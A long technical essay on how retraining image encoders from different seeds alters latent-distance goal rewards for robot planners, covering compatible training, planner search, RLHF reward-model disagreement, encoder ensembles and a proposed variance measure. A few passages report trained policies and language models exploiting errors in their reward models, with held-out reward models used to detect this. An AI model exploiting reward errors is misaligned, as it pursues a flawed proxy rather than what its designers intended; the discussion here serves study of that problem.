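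The trade-off can be avoided. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added a penalty for pairs of same-class images whose cosine similarity is below a set value, and for pairs from different classes whose similarity is above a second, lower value. They recommend values of around 0.9 and 0.5, or distances of 0.45 and 1 between unit-length latents. On a large collection of species photographs, the penalty cut inconsistency by 54% for one encoder and raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour was the right species from 83.9% to 84.8%. Because the designer sets these distances in advance, the penalty might also make thresholds more stable across seeds, though Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test this. The penalty requires class labels, which most goal-image agents lack.

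For an agent, each goal plays the role of a class. Suppose ε = 1 allows the cup to be 1 cm off when the mark is in the middle of the table, but 4 cm off near the edge, where the encoder has seen few images. Retraining with a new seed might change these tolerances to 3 cm in the middle and 1 cm near the edge. Dividing ε by three would roughly restore the tolerance in the middle, but it would reduce the tolerance near the edge to a third of a centimetre. The designer would have to calibrate ε separately for each goal, and do so again after each retraining.

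In *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in one room of a maze. With an ordinary encoder, the predicted reward stayed high across most of that room, and in one episode the robot turned back near the goal and ran out of time. With an encoder trained to give sparse latents, the predicted value rose steadily as the robot approached. These are predicted rewards, not latent distances, but a success threshold on the ordinary encoder's flat signal would either accept most of the room or depend on noise.

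### Training the new encoder to match the old one

Image-search companies have a strong reason to keep encoders compatible, because a new encoder otherwise forces them to recompute the latents of millions of stored images. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, defined what it would take to avoid this. Applied to a state s and a goal latent stored from the old encoder, their strict criterion is:

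- If s achieves the goal, ‖e_new(s) − e_old(g)‖ ≤ ‖e_old(s) − e_old(g)‖.
- If s does not achieve it, ‖e_new(s) − e_old(g)‖ ≥ ‖e_old(s) − e_old(g)‖.

If retraining only moved successes closer to the goal and failures farther from it, a fixed threshold ε would still correctly classify every case it had classified correctly before.

Checking all pairs is impractical, so Shen and colleagues trained for the criterion indirectly. They kept the classifier that had been part of the old network and, while training the new encoder, added a penalty whenever this frozen classifier misread the new latents. They tested the method on face recognition, with twice as many people in the new encoder's training data. The table gives the share of matching pairs accepted when 0.01% of non-matching pairs are also accepted:

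| Encoder for the first image | Encoder for the second image | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.86% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with a penalty on distance from the old latents | Old | 3.10% |
| New, compatible training | Old | 80.25% |
| New, compatible training | Same new encoder | 85.36% |
| New, trained independently | Same new encoder | 86.96% |

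Making the new encoder compatible with the old one lowered accuracy by 1.6 points here, and it failed in some cases, such as when the two encoders used very different training losses. The 0.0% overstates the problem for an agent, which can encode its goal image again with the new encoder. Even a rotation between two encoders, which leaves distances within each one unchanged, would ruin comparisons across them. The 80.25% does not show that the old threshold still works, because this measure sets a new threshold for each pair of encoders to reach the 0.01% rate.

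Later work often uses a weaker criterion. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neighborhood Consensus Contrastive Learning for Backward-Compatible Representation* that the strict criterion is unnecessary for search and can harm the new encoder. They require only that each new latent be closer to old latents of its own class than to those of other classes. This requirement preserves neither the success threshold nor the ranking of states by distance to a goal. Suppose a state that achieves goal g is 3 from g and 4 from another goal k, while a state that achieves k is 1 from k and 2 from g. Both states meet the requirement, but the state that achieves k is closer to g than the state that achieves g.

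Another approach is to train the new encoder freely and then learn a map from its latents to the old ones. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) favours maps close to rotations. An exact rotation would not change the distances between the new latents, so it could not restore the old threshold for an agent that encodes both images with the new encoder. A more flexible map could restore it, but *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes that forcing an exact match to the old latents can discard the new encoder's improvements.

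In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) avoid both special training and learned maps by using a classifier's outputs as the latent. The latent has one number per class, so independently trained classifiers share the same axes. They prove that Shen and colleagues' inequalities then hold on average, provided that each class forms a cluster of a particular shape and the clusters tighten with every update. Individual states near the threshold can still cross it, because the guarantee is only an average. The method also needs a shared list of classes, which an encoder trained on unlabelled robot video does not have.

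Compatible training also preserves the old encoder's mistakes. The strict criterion does not require the new encoder to place wrongly accepted states farther from the goal, so a tipped cup that counted as success before can still count after retraining. If the designer only wants the threshold to keep its meaning, it is simpler to continue computing the reward with the old encoder and use the new one for everything else. The definition of success would still depend on the seed of the first training run.

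## Whether the differences reach the agent's behaviour

Retraining an encoder can change how the reward ranks states with little effect on how often the agent succeeds. In planning tests, LeWorldModel's success rate varied by only a few points across training seeds. But agents with equal success rates can still behave differently, and in an older experiment with language models, retraining the reward led to clearly different choices.

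### How a search absorbs or amplifies a difference

LeWorldModel's planner averages the best 30 of its 300 candidate action sequences and samples again around that average. If two encoders rank the same 30 sequences highest but in a different order, the plan is therefore the same. Replanning also reduces the effect of encoder differences, because the agent sees where its last plan led and can correct the error.

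Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much the final choice matters. They took two released world models, both built on the DINOv2 encoder, and ran every candidate from the planner's last round in the simulator. The table shows one model's success rates in a maze, over 144 episodes:

| | Small search (5 rounds of 64) | Full search (30 rounds of 300) |
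|---|---|---|
| Last-round candidate with the smallest latent distance | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| Random last-round candidate | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| At least one last-round candidate succeeds | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Planner with replanning | 89.6% | 91.0% |

After the full search, the candidate nearest to the goal in latent space did no better than a random candidate from the final round. A retrained encoder that only reordered those final candidates would hardly change the result, but one that led the earlier rounds to different candidates still could.

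Choosing candidates by latent distance also worked less well in the last round of search than in the first. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, it scored about 0.6 in the last round of a small search and 0.3 to 0.4 in the first, both in the maze and on Push-T. The candidates in the last round have similar latent distances, and most of the studies of classifiers and embeddings found that comparisons between similar distances were the least stable across seeds.

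A search can also amplify an encoder's errors. Suppose 300 candidates are equally good, but the encoder's distances contain independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The encoder will underestimate the distance of the candidate that appears nearest to the goal by about 2.9σ, on average. A second encoder with unrelated errors would, on average, place that candidate no nearer than the others. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for learned planning costs in general, where the optimizer keeps returning to action sequences whose errors are favourable. This may be why a larger search budget made most pretrained encoders do worse in Ma and colleagues' test.

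Absorption is more likely when the agent can reach the goal itself, and amplification when it has to settle for whatever looks closest.

### LeWorldModel with three training seeds

You and colleagues trained LeWorldModel from three seeds and tested all three models on the same pairs of start and goal, 300 for each task and goal distance. They ran the planner three times on each pair. They also tried a different distance, which follows a path through neighbouring latents instead of a straight line. These are the success rates for the farthest goals, with the three seeds in the same order throughout:

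| Task | Steps to the goal | Straight-line distance | Path through neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27%, 32%, 31% | 95%, 96%, 86% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 100 | 81%, 81%, 82% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Cube | 100 | 35%, 36%, 35% | 51%, 54%, 51% |
| Push-T | 100 | 13%, 13%, 13% | 28%, 25%, 24% |

With the straight-line distance, the three seeds scored within 5 points of one another on every task and at every goal distance. The model that Maes and colleagues released, from a separate training run, did about as well on these farthest goals (28%, 83%, 35% and 12%).

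You et al. mapped the latent distance in TwoRoom, and the maps show why the planner failed there. The latent distance rose sharply a short way from the goal, but in some places much farther away it was lower than in the surrounding area, and the planner got stuck in those places. In one failed episode, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where the latent distance was in the lowest 3% of all positions, although the shortest path to the goal was still 83 pixels long.

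More accurate predictions did not help the planner reach the farthest goals. It reached 19% of them when the simulator supplied the exact result of every candidate, compared with 24% when it used the learned predictor on the same 100 pairs. Quadrupling the number of candidates raised the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

The planner may have done slightly worse with exact predictions because the learned predictor's errors sometimes carry the dot past a barrier in the latent distance. With exact predictions, it missed 16 of the nearest goals, but it reached 11 of those with the learned predictor. Retraining LeWorldModel also produces a new predictor, so behaviour can change even when both encoders give the same distances.

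The success rates cover three seeds, but the maps of false regions come from one trained model. Models trained from other seeds could have false regions in the same places or in different ones, and the nearly equal success rates are consistent with either. If one model reaches 27% of the goals and another reaches 32%, the second might reach all of the goals that the first does, or none of them. You et al. recorded the outcome for every pair, so someone with those records could count the overlap.

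### Why the third seed gained less

To compute the path-based distance, You et al. encode 5,000 training images and connect two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of each connection is the straight-line distance between its ends. To score a candidate, they connect its predicted latent and the goal's latent each to the four nearest points in the network, then find the shortest route between them. If the two latents are already close neighbours, they use the straight-line distance instead.

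The improvement comes from measuring distance along the route. When You et al. kept the 5,000 points but measured straight lines between them, success on the farthest TwoRoom goals was 41% with the first seed, compared with 95% for route distances.

They built three such networks for each trained model, using a different sample of images and a different set of 100 pairs for each network. One of the third seed's networks contained two connections that crossed the wall between the rooms. The planner reached the goal in only 16% of attempts on the 33 pairs whose shortest route used one of these false shortcuts, compared with 96% on the other 67. Its overall success rate was 69% with that network and between 93 and 98% with the other eight, across all three seeds.

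The encoders from the other two seeds processed the same sample of images without this failure. Retraining had changed only a few distances between neighbouring latents, but the shortest-path calculation turned those changes into many failures. The encoder that failed did well with the other two samples, so the failure came from the combination of seed and sample. When You et al. halved the number of images with the first seed, one wall-crossing connection appeared and success also dropped by 22 points, although halving the sample changed other connections too.

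Routes through neighbouring latents resemble geodesic distances, which varied less than straight-line distances across Syrota and colleagues' models. But the routes lack the theoretical guarantee that geodesic distances have, because You and colleagues measure each connection in the latent space, so stretching that space changes the connection's length.

### How much success varies without retraining

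To judge a spread across training seeds, one needs to know how much success varies when the encoder stays the same. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, provide such a comparison. Their system, Temporal-Distance-JEPA, adds to LeWorldModel a learned estimate of how many steps separate two states. Its main results average over ten seeds, but these are seeds for the planner's random search, with one trained model throughout. The values after ± are standard deviations over the ten:

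| Task | LeWorldModel | Temporal-Distance-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4 ± 1.3% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| Reacher | 96.0 ± 1.9% | 97.0 ± 2.4% |
| Push-T | 83.6 ± 3.2% | 86.0 ± 4.2% |
| Cube | 68.0 ± 2.8% | 82.2 ± 2.9% |

On Push-T, Bai and Xiong also report three training runs of Temporal-Distance-JEPA, which averaged 85.3 ± 4.2%. The spread is the same as across planner seeds, so no effect of the training seed is visible. An effect could still exist, because there were only three runs, each test had only 50 episodes, and training continued from partly trained checkpoints.

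Other tests of fixed models found similar or larger variation. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across five planner seeds for LeWorldModel. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) found that an unchanged model's success rate could vary by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds. They estimate that a 50-episode test cannot detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points.

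Larger tests can detect smaller effects, but they don't show whether two models fail on the same goals. *Zhengrong* (2026) trained another world model from two seeds and tested each on 300 episodes per task. Both solved 283 on Reacher, and their spread was below 1 point on TwoRoom and Cube. The 17 episodes each model failed on Reacher could be the same or entirely different.

A goal-by-goal comparison of retrained encoders would first need to measure how often outcomes differ between attempts with the same encoder. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a planner attempted 50 maze tasks three times with the same frozen model, and the outcome varied across attempts on 48% of the tasks. A difference between two encoders would suggest an effect of retraining only if it were larger than the difference between two attempts with one encoder.

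Choices other than the seed may have much larger effects. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared four trained versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away. Three came from an independent reproduction, and the fourth was the released model:

| Model | Rank correlation of latent with true distance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, run 2 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Reproduction, run 0 | 0.846 | 66% |
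| Reproduction, phase 2 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released | 0.423 | 14% |

The two better models used one past frame instead of three and a simpler encoding of actions, and pixel scaling also differed, so Singh cannot separate the effects of these factors. Each model comes from a single seed, and the reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), warns that the differences it reports might not hold under a new initialization. But a gap of 66 points is far larger than any that You and colleagues found between seeds.

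An accurate ranking is not always enough for good planning. Across three training runs on Push-T, Bai and Xiong's learned estimate had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the number of steps between states, compared with 0.79 for straight-line distance. But planning succeeded in 69% of episodes with the learned estimate and 86% with straight-line distance. Almost all the failures with the learned estimate happened after the pusher had touched the block, when success depended on small adjustments. Retraining could therefore change many comparisons between distant states with little effect on planning, while a few changes among nearly finished states could affect it a great deal.

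### An older case: reward models for language

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how retraining changes the reward a language model gets from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score answers. They pretrained five networks from different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest reward models agreed with human judgments of summaries at similar rates, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

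They then had each reward model pick the best of several summaries of the same text. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same one:

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

With 16 options, models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. This was true at all three sizes and for answers in a dialogue task.

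Part of the apparent improvement depended on the seed. By the choosing model's scores, the best of 64 summaries was 2.21 points better than an average one. By the scores of models from other pretraining seeds, it was 1.68 points better, or 76% as much. The proportion was also 76% when there were two summaries to choose from. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this proportion equals the correlation between two models' scores for the same text. The formula applied earlier to image classifiers then predicts that the models order 22% of pairs differently, which matches the first row. These calculations are not in the paper. Models that disagree moderately about pairs thus disagree widely about which summary is best.

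As a language model was trained on the reward, the reward models' scores for its answers agreed less and less. Agreement fell most when only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the trained model is highly tuned to the particular reward model used to train it.

These results are compatible with those of You and colleagues, because two reward models can select different summaries of equal quality, just as two encoders can give equal success rates with different behaviour. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect with goal images. Every encoder gives the highest reward to the goal image itself, whereas reward models have no such point in common. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text each network was trained on, so the experiment varied more than the random initialization.

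Later work on language models gives further reasons to check individual seeds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of training a reward model and then training a language model on it. In some seeds, the language model strongly exploited errors in its reward, and the paper's methods for choosing each cycle's starting point could not correct this. An average over seeds can hide such cases. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that different reward models can be best for different initial policies, even when those policies are equally good. If the same holds for goal-image rewards, the retrained encoder that works better for one robot policy may work worse for another.

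### What an ensemble of encoders can correct

One remedy is to train several encoders and combine their rewards. The combination has to use distances, because the encoders' latents may differ by a rotation, which would make averaged coordinates meaningless. Each encoder also needs its own predictor for planning, so five encoders take roughly five times the computation.

Distances from different encoders must be on a common scale before they are averaged. In the first cup example, the displaced cup is at distance 3 under both encoders, and the tipped cup is at 2 under the first and 4 under the second, so both cups average 3. Doubling all of the second encoder's latents raises the average to 4.5 for the displaced cup and 5 for the tipped cup. The displaced cup then has the smaller average only because the scale changed. Dividing each encoder's distances by that encoder's typical distance prevents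 this. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem, because each reward model could add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. They solved it by penalizing scores far from zero during training.

A more cautious rule uses the largest distance that any encoder gives, which is 3 for the displaced cup and 4 for the tipped one. This avoids a high reward for a state that one encoder wrongly places near the goal, but it also gives a good state a low reward if one encoder wrongly places it far away. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, cautious rules and averages gave similar results, and the average was usually the best or close to it.

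To see how much averaging can help, split an encoder's error for a state into a part that all retrained encoders share, with variance B, and an independent part with variance U. The average of k encoders has error variance

B + U/k

If B and U are equal, five encoders remove 40% of the error variance, and no number of encoders can remove more than half.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries chosen from 64 options by a single large reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to only 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed, but to 90.0% when their pretraining seeds differed. For encoders, this suggests retraining each one from scratch, because five new predictors on top of one frozen DINOv2 would share all of the encoder's errors.

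Training on the averaged reward still led to exploits that all five models rewarded. In the dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had that format. Summaries became twice as long.

Some of the largest errors in latent distance also appear to be shared between encoders. Singh found that latent distance in TwoRoom stops rising at about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly beyond 120, and that the released model has almost the same pattern. Averaging the distances from several such encoders could correct falsely low distances that occur in different places for different seeds. However, the average would still be nearly flat far from the goal, so the planner would have little to guide it there.

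The problem also occurs with a different kind of encoder. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) found that distances between latents from the pretrained image encoder I-JEPA misled a planner in two maze-like tasks. Keeping the encoder fixed and training a small network to adjust its latents raised success from 54% to 98% in one task and from 82% to 96% in the other. This corrected the distance with a single encoder, as the routes through neighbouring latents did.

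An ensemble also cannot restore information that none of its encoders kept. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that when actions affect only a small part of the image, an encoder can discard information about the pusher and the objects and still meet its training objective. Several such encoders would all produce latent distances that ignore the objects' positions.

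An extra encoder can be held out of the ensemble and used as a check. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this method for language models, where a held-out reward model scores the trained model's outputs and the gap between that score and the training reward measures how far training has exploited the training reward's peculiarities. For a robot, the held-out encoder would measure the distance to the goal from the states the robot reaches. If the robot keeps getting closer under the encoder that supplies its reward but not under the held-out one, it is probably exploiting an error specific to the first. This check would miss errors that both encoders share.

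## Using disagreement to measure what the learning algorithm adds to the goal

Retrained encoders all get the same goal image and the same data, so any disagreement among their rewards comes from the training runs and not from the designer. The algorithm's share is the fraction of a reward's variance that comes from differences among these encoders. Neither this measure nor its derivation comes from a published paper.

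### The algorithm's share

To measure the algorithm's share for one goal, we first standardize each encoder's rewards over a fixed set of states by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The standardized rewards zᵢ(s) of encoder i then have mean 0 and variance 1 over the states. For each state, we compute the variance of zᵢ(s) across the n encoders, with n − 1 in the denominator. The algorithm's share is the average of these variances over the states. We don't need to divide it by the total variance, which is 1.

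The share has a simple relation to correlation. The variance of n numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them. For encoders i and j, half the squared difference, averaged over the states, is

½ E[(zᵢ − zⱼ)²] = ½ (1 + 1 − 2ρᵢⱼ) = 1 − ρᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two rewards. Averaging over all pairs of encoders gives

share = 1 − (mean correlation between encoders)

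The squared EPIC distance is (1 − ρ)/2, so the share is also twice the mean squared EPIC distance on the same states. Computing the EPIC distance requires canonicalizing the rewards first, which for a latent-distance reward only subtracts a constant.

Here are three invented encoders and four states of the cup. The second encoder's distances are about twice as large as the others':

| State | Distances to the goal | Standardized rewards | Variance |
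|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, 1 cm off | 1, 2, 2 | 1.34, 1.34, 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Tipped over on the mark | 2, 6, 1 | 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Upright, 3 cm off | 3, 4, 3 | −0.45, 0.45, −0.45 | 0.27 |
| Upright, 8 cm off | 4, 8, 4 | −1.34, −1.34, −1.34 | 0 |

The variances average 0.33, so a third of the reward's variance comes from the training runs. The correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.67, which leaves the same third. The table also shows what the encoders disagree about, with the tipped cup accounting for 60% of the total.

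The share is 0 if all encoders give the same rewards up to scale and an added constant, and about 1 if their rewards are unrelated. It can exceed 1 when encoders rank states in opposite orders. Standardizing removes changes of scale, so a low share does not mean a success threshold set for one encoder will work for another. For a planner that uses only the order of the distances, one should replace the distances with ranks before standardizing.

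Published correlations give a rough estimate of the share that the learning algorithm adds. For the last layer of Mehrer and colleagues' classifiers, Euclidean distances imply a share of about 14% for single images and 2.5% for category averages. These figures cover distances between all pairs of images, so they can hide disagreement about one goal. Eisenstein and colleagues' language reward models have a correlation of about 0.76 across pretraining seeds, which implies a share of about 24%. In the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues, the share would be zero for perfectly trained encoders.

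### Counting the disagreement in bits

The share gives all states equal weight, but an agent's behaviour may depend only on which reachable state has the highest reward. Let p(s) be the fraction of retrained encoders that rank candidate s nearest to the goal. The entropy of this choice, in bits, is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

H is 0 bits if every encoder ranks the same candidate nearest, and 1 bit if half of them choose one candidate and half another. In the example, two encoders choose the cup 1 cm off and one chooses the tipped cup, so H is 0.92 bits. Singling out one of four candidates takes 2 bits, so the seed supplies 0.92 bits and everything the runs have in common supplies the other 1.08.

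Entropy and share can differ widely. If two states are almost tied for nearest, tiny differences between encoders can produce a full bit of entropy while the share stays near zero. If the encoders agree on the nearest state and disagree about all the others, the entropy is zero and the share is high.

The candidates should be states that the agent can reach. Every encoder ranks the goal image nearest, so including it makes the entropy zero, which is correct only if the agent can restore the scene exactly. Near-duplicates make the entropy too high, because two frames that differ by a millimetre count as different choices. Grouping frames by outcome, such as "upright on the mark" and "tipped over", avoids this.

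Using few encoders also limits the measured entropy, because ten encoders can yield at most 3.3 bits. A safer estimate uses the probability c that two encoders choose the same candidate, since the entropy is at least −log₂ c. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models from different pretraining seeds picked the same one of 64 summaries 26% of the time. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds therefore supplied at least 1.9 of the 6 bits needed to pick a summary.

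### A crossed experiment

Disagreement among encoders trained with different seeds of one recipe measures only what the seed contributes. To include the engineering settings, one would train encoders with every combination of them. Three latent dimensions (192, 256 and 384), two architectures, two kinds of normalization and five seeds per combination would require 60 encoders, which is feasible for a model as quick to train as LeWorldModel. The goal images, data and training objective would stay fixed, and all 60 encoders would score the same states.

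The variance then splits into a part for each setting, a part for each interaction between settings, and a part for the seed. An interaction means that the effect of one setting depends on another. The parts follow from the mean correlations between different kinds of pairs. Here is an invented example with two settings, in which the two encoders in a pair always have different seeds:

| What the two encoders have in common | Mean correlation |
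|---|---|
| Dimension and architecture | 0.90 |
| Architecture only | 0.85 |
| Dimension only | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.72 |

| Source of variance | Calculation | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 − 0.90 | 10% |
| Architecture | 0.85 − 0.72 | 13% |
| Dimension | 0.75 − 0.72 | 3% |
| Interaction of the two | 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.75 + 0.72 | 2% |
| Common to all encoders | 0.72 | 72% |

Adding normalization makes eight kinds of pairs, and the same subtractions apply. Normalization may well interact with architecture, since the transformer's final normalization obstructed LeWorldModel's penalty.

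The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes, so the analysis must treat the seeds of each combination of settings as separate draws. The result also depends on the range of settings tested. Including a dimension of 32, at which LeWorldModel would probably fail, would increase the part of the disagreement due to dimension. The experiment should therefore use only settings that a designer might seriously choose.

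No published study appears to have run this experiment on latent-distance rewards, or even to have measured how much of the variance in such a reward is due to the seed. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) has a small table with a similar layout, which gives success rates for robot policies trained on top of four pretrained encoders with three seeds each. A simple split of the variance in those rates attributes 91% to the choice of encoder and 9% to the seed. But the table reports success rather than reward, and the seeds affected only the training of the policies, since the encoders were already trained.

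### An earlier split of variance

The largest comparable experiment is older and measured a different quantity, disentanglement, which is the degree to which each latent coordinate tracks a single property of the scene, such as an object's position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained and scored more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, combining six training objectives, six regularization strengths and 50 seeds on each of seven image collections. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions.

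On average, the objective explained 37% of the variance in these scores. The objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a good seed and a bad regularization strength often beat runs with a good regularization strength and a bad seed.

The average hides large differences. This table gives the seed's part of the variance for two of the six scores:

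| Image collection | BetaVAE score | DCI score |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 96% | 31% |
| dSprites | 41% | 23% |
| SmallNORB | 13% | 11% |
| Scream-dSprites | 7% | 26% |

Both columns describe the same trained models, so how important the seed appears depends heavily on what is measured. Even a 96% share of the variance could be a small effect, because the total variance would be very small if nearly all the models had similar scores.

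These percentages do not carry over to a distance reward. Rotating the latent space can destroy disentanglement without changing any distance, so the seed could strongly affect disentanglement scores and have no effect on the reward. The seed could also change the reward without changing the scores, because two encoders with equal scores can rank states differently.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognize a good seed without labels. Reconstruction error, for example, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Researchers still use it to select seeds. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained each model from ten seeds and reported, for each family of models, the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper acknowledges that these results show the best case rather than the expected one.

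### Why a low share does not credit the designer

Even if retraining hardly changes the reward, the designer may not have determined the goal. The encoders may agree for reasons unrelated to what the designer wanted, for example because none of them registers tilt.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders repeatedly and counted how many pairs of runs agreed, within a small tolerance, on the distances between test inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed, however much data they used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples. With that much data, a designer who added weight decay would see disagreement fall almost to zero without specifying anything more about the goal.

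Braun and colleagues' result on linear networks makes the problem worse, because two penalties can each allow only one set of distances, with the two sets being different. Two designers with the same intentions could therefore each measure a share of zero and still have different rewards. A crossed experiment would reveal this only if it also varied the penalty.

The effect may be weaker in practical networks. Shi and colleagues predicted that image networks trained without weight decay would not reliably agree on which inputs were neighbours, but when they trained such networks on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed.

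Encoders used for control may share errors too. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that in TwoRoom, latent distance in the world models it tested did not capture the distance to the goal, while a separately learned estimate of the remaining cost did. In the same task, You and colleagues drew a flat map to preserve the straight-line distances between LeWorldModel's latents and found that it folds the floor plan onto itself. If retrained encoders all distort the rooms in the same way, the share will be low even though the agent gets stuck.

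A high share is more informative, because it limits how well the recipe can match the designer's intention. Suppose one could write the intended reward as a standardized function t(s). The encoders' average correlation with t is the average over states of t(s) times the encoders' mean standardized reward. This cannot exceed the standard deviation of that mean reward, which for a large number of encoders is

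√(1 − share)

If the share is a third, the average correlation with the intended reward can be at most 0.82, while a share of zero allows any correlation. This bound is also a new derivation. The share is a lower limit on what training adds to the goal, because it misses everything that all the runs add in the same way.

### Which states and whose choices

The share depends on which states it is computed over, as strongly as the EPIC distance does. For the two encoders in the five-state example, it is 0.25% over all five states, 6% over G, A and B, and 200% over A and B alone. A published share would mean little without a description of the states used.

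The algorithm's share also depends on which choices are credited to the designer. In the invented crossed experiment, it is 10% if architecture and latent dimension count as the designer's decisions, and 28% if they do not. A reasonable rule is to credit a choice to the designer to the extent that they made it for its effect on what counts as near the goal. This rule credits the designer with Molin and colleagues' table of desired similarities, but not with a latent dimension copied from an earlier paper.

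Many choices fall in between. Maes and colleagues chose 192 dimensions for LeWorldModel by success rate. Success is defined by the intended goal, so this choice passes some information about the goal to the encoder. The same happens if a designer trains ten seeds and keeps the one that succeeds most often. Since people will classify such choices differently, a study should publish the whole split.

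A high share of disagreement can also be harmless. Suppose the recorded frames vary in brightness and each encoder gives brightness a different weight. The encoders will disagree about many frames, but an agent that cannot change the lighting never has to choose between a bright state and a dark one. Recomputing the share with frames of equal brightness would show whether any important disagreement remains. Disagreement about which of two failures is worse also matters little if the agent can easily avoid both.

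### Would all good encoders agree?

Encoders trained by the same method may agree only because they share that method. Agreement among good encoders of every kind would be harder to attribute to any one method, as Gleave and colleagues argued for rewards learned by different methods.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their latents converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. In the ideal case, they would agree on all distances, and no factor in the crossed experiment would contribute to disagreement. The designer would still not have supplied the whole goal, because the structure of the world would determine what the goal image left open. That is good only if the world's similarities are the ones the designer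 cares about.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. The main dispute is about distances. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the correlation between language models' capability and their similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours.

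You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that agreement extends beyond neighbours. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and found that more capable models shared more links. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened. Each shared link counted with weight

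exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. Their middle setting was τ = 0.01, at which a 5% mismatch reduces the weight to less than 1%. Failing so strict a test is weak evidence against approximate agreement on distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute both results. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to neighbour overlap. They also attribute the fall in CKA partly to Gröger and colleagues' decision to apply their correction to the best score over all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, which had only three sizes, this procedure changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence on distances "remains open".

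Even where the trend is clear, the agreement can be slight. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 9.1% with 256 images to 0.85% with 16,384. Nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together, so the test depends on smaller differences in distance. For four pairs of language models that differed only in their seed, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the set. This is encouraging for retrained encoders because it suggests that the differences between seeds shrink along with the distances, unlike the fixed-size errors in the simple model of coarse and fine rankings.

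Changing the training objective can change the sizes of distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, two standard contrastive objectives lead to the same order. If one gives a squared distance D, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant of the setting. A share computed from ranks would then go to zero, but one computed from the distances would not. Convergence was slow in simulations. With up to 268 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed on the exact order of the 28 distances among eight inputs. With 17 billion examples, 94 pairs did.

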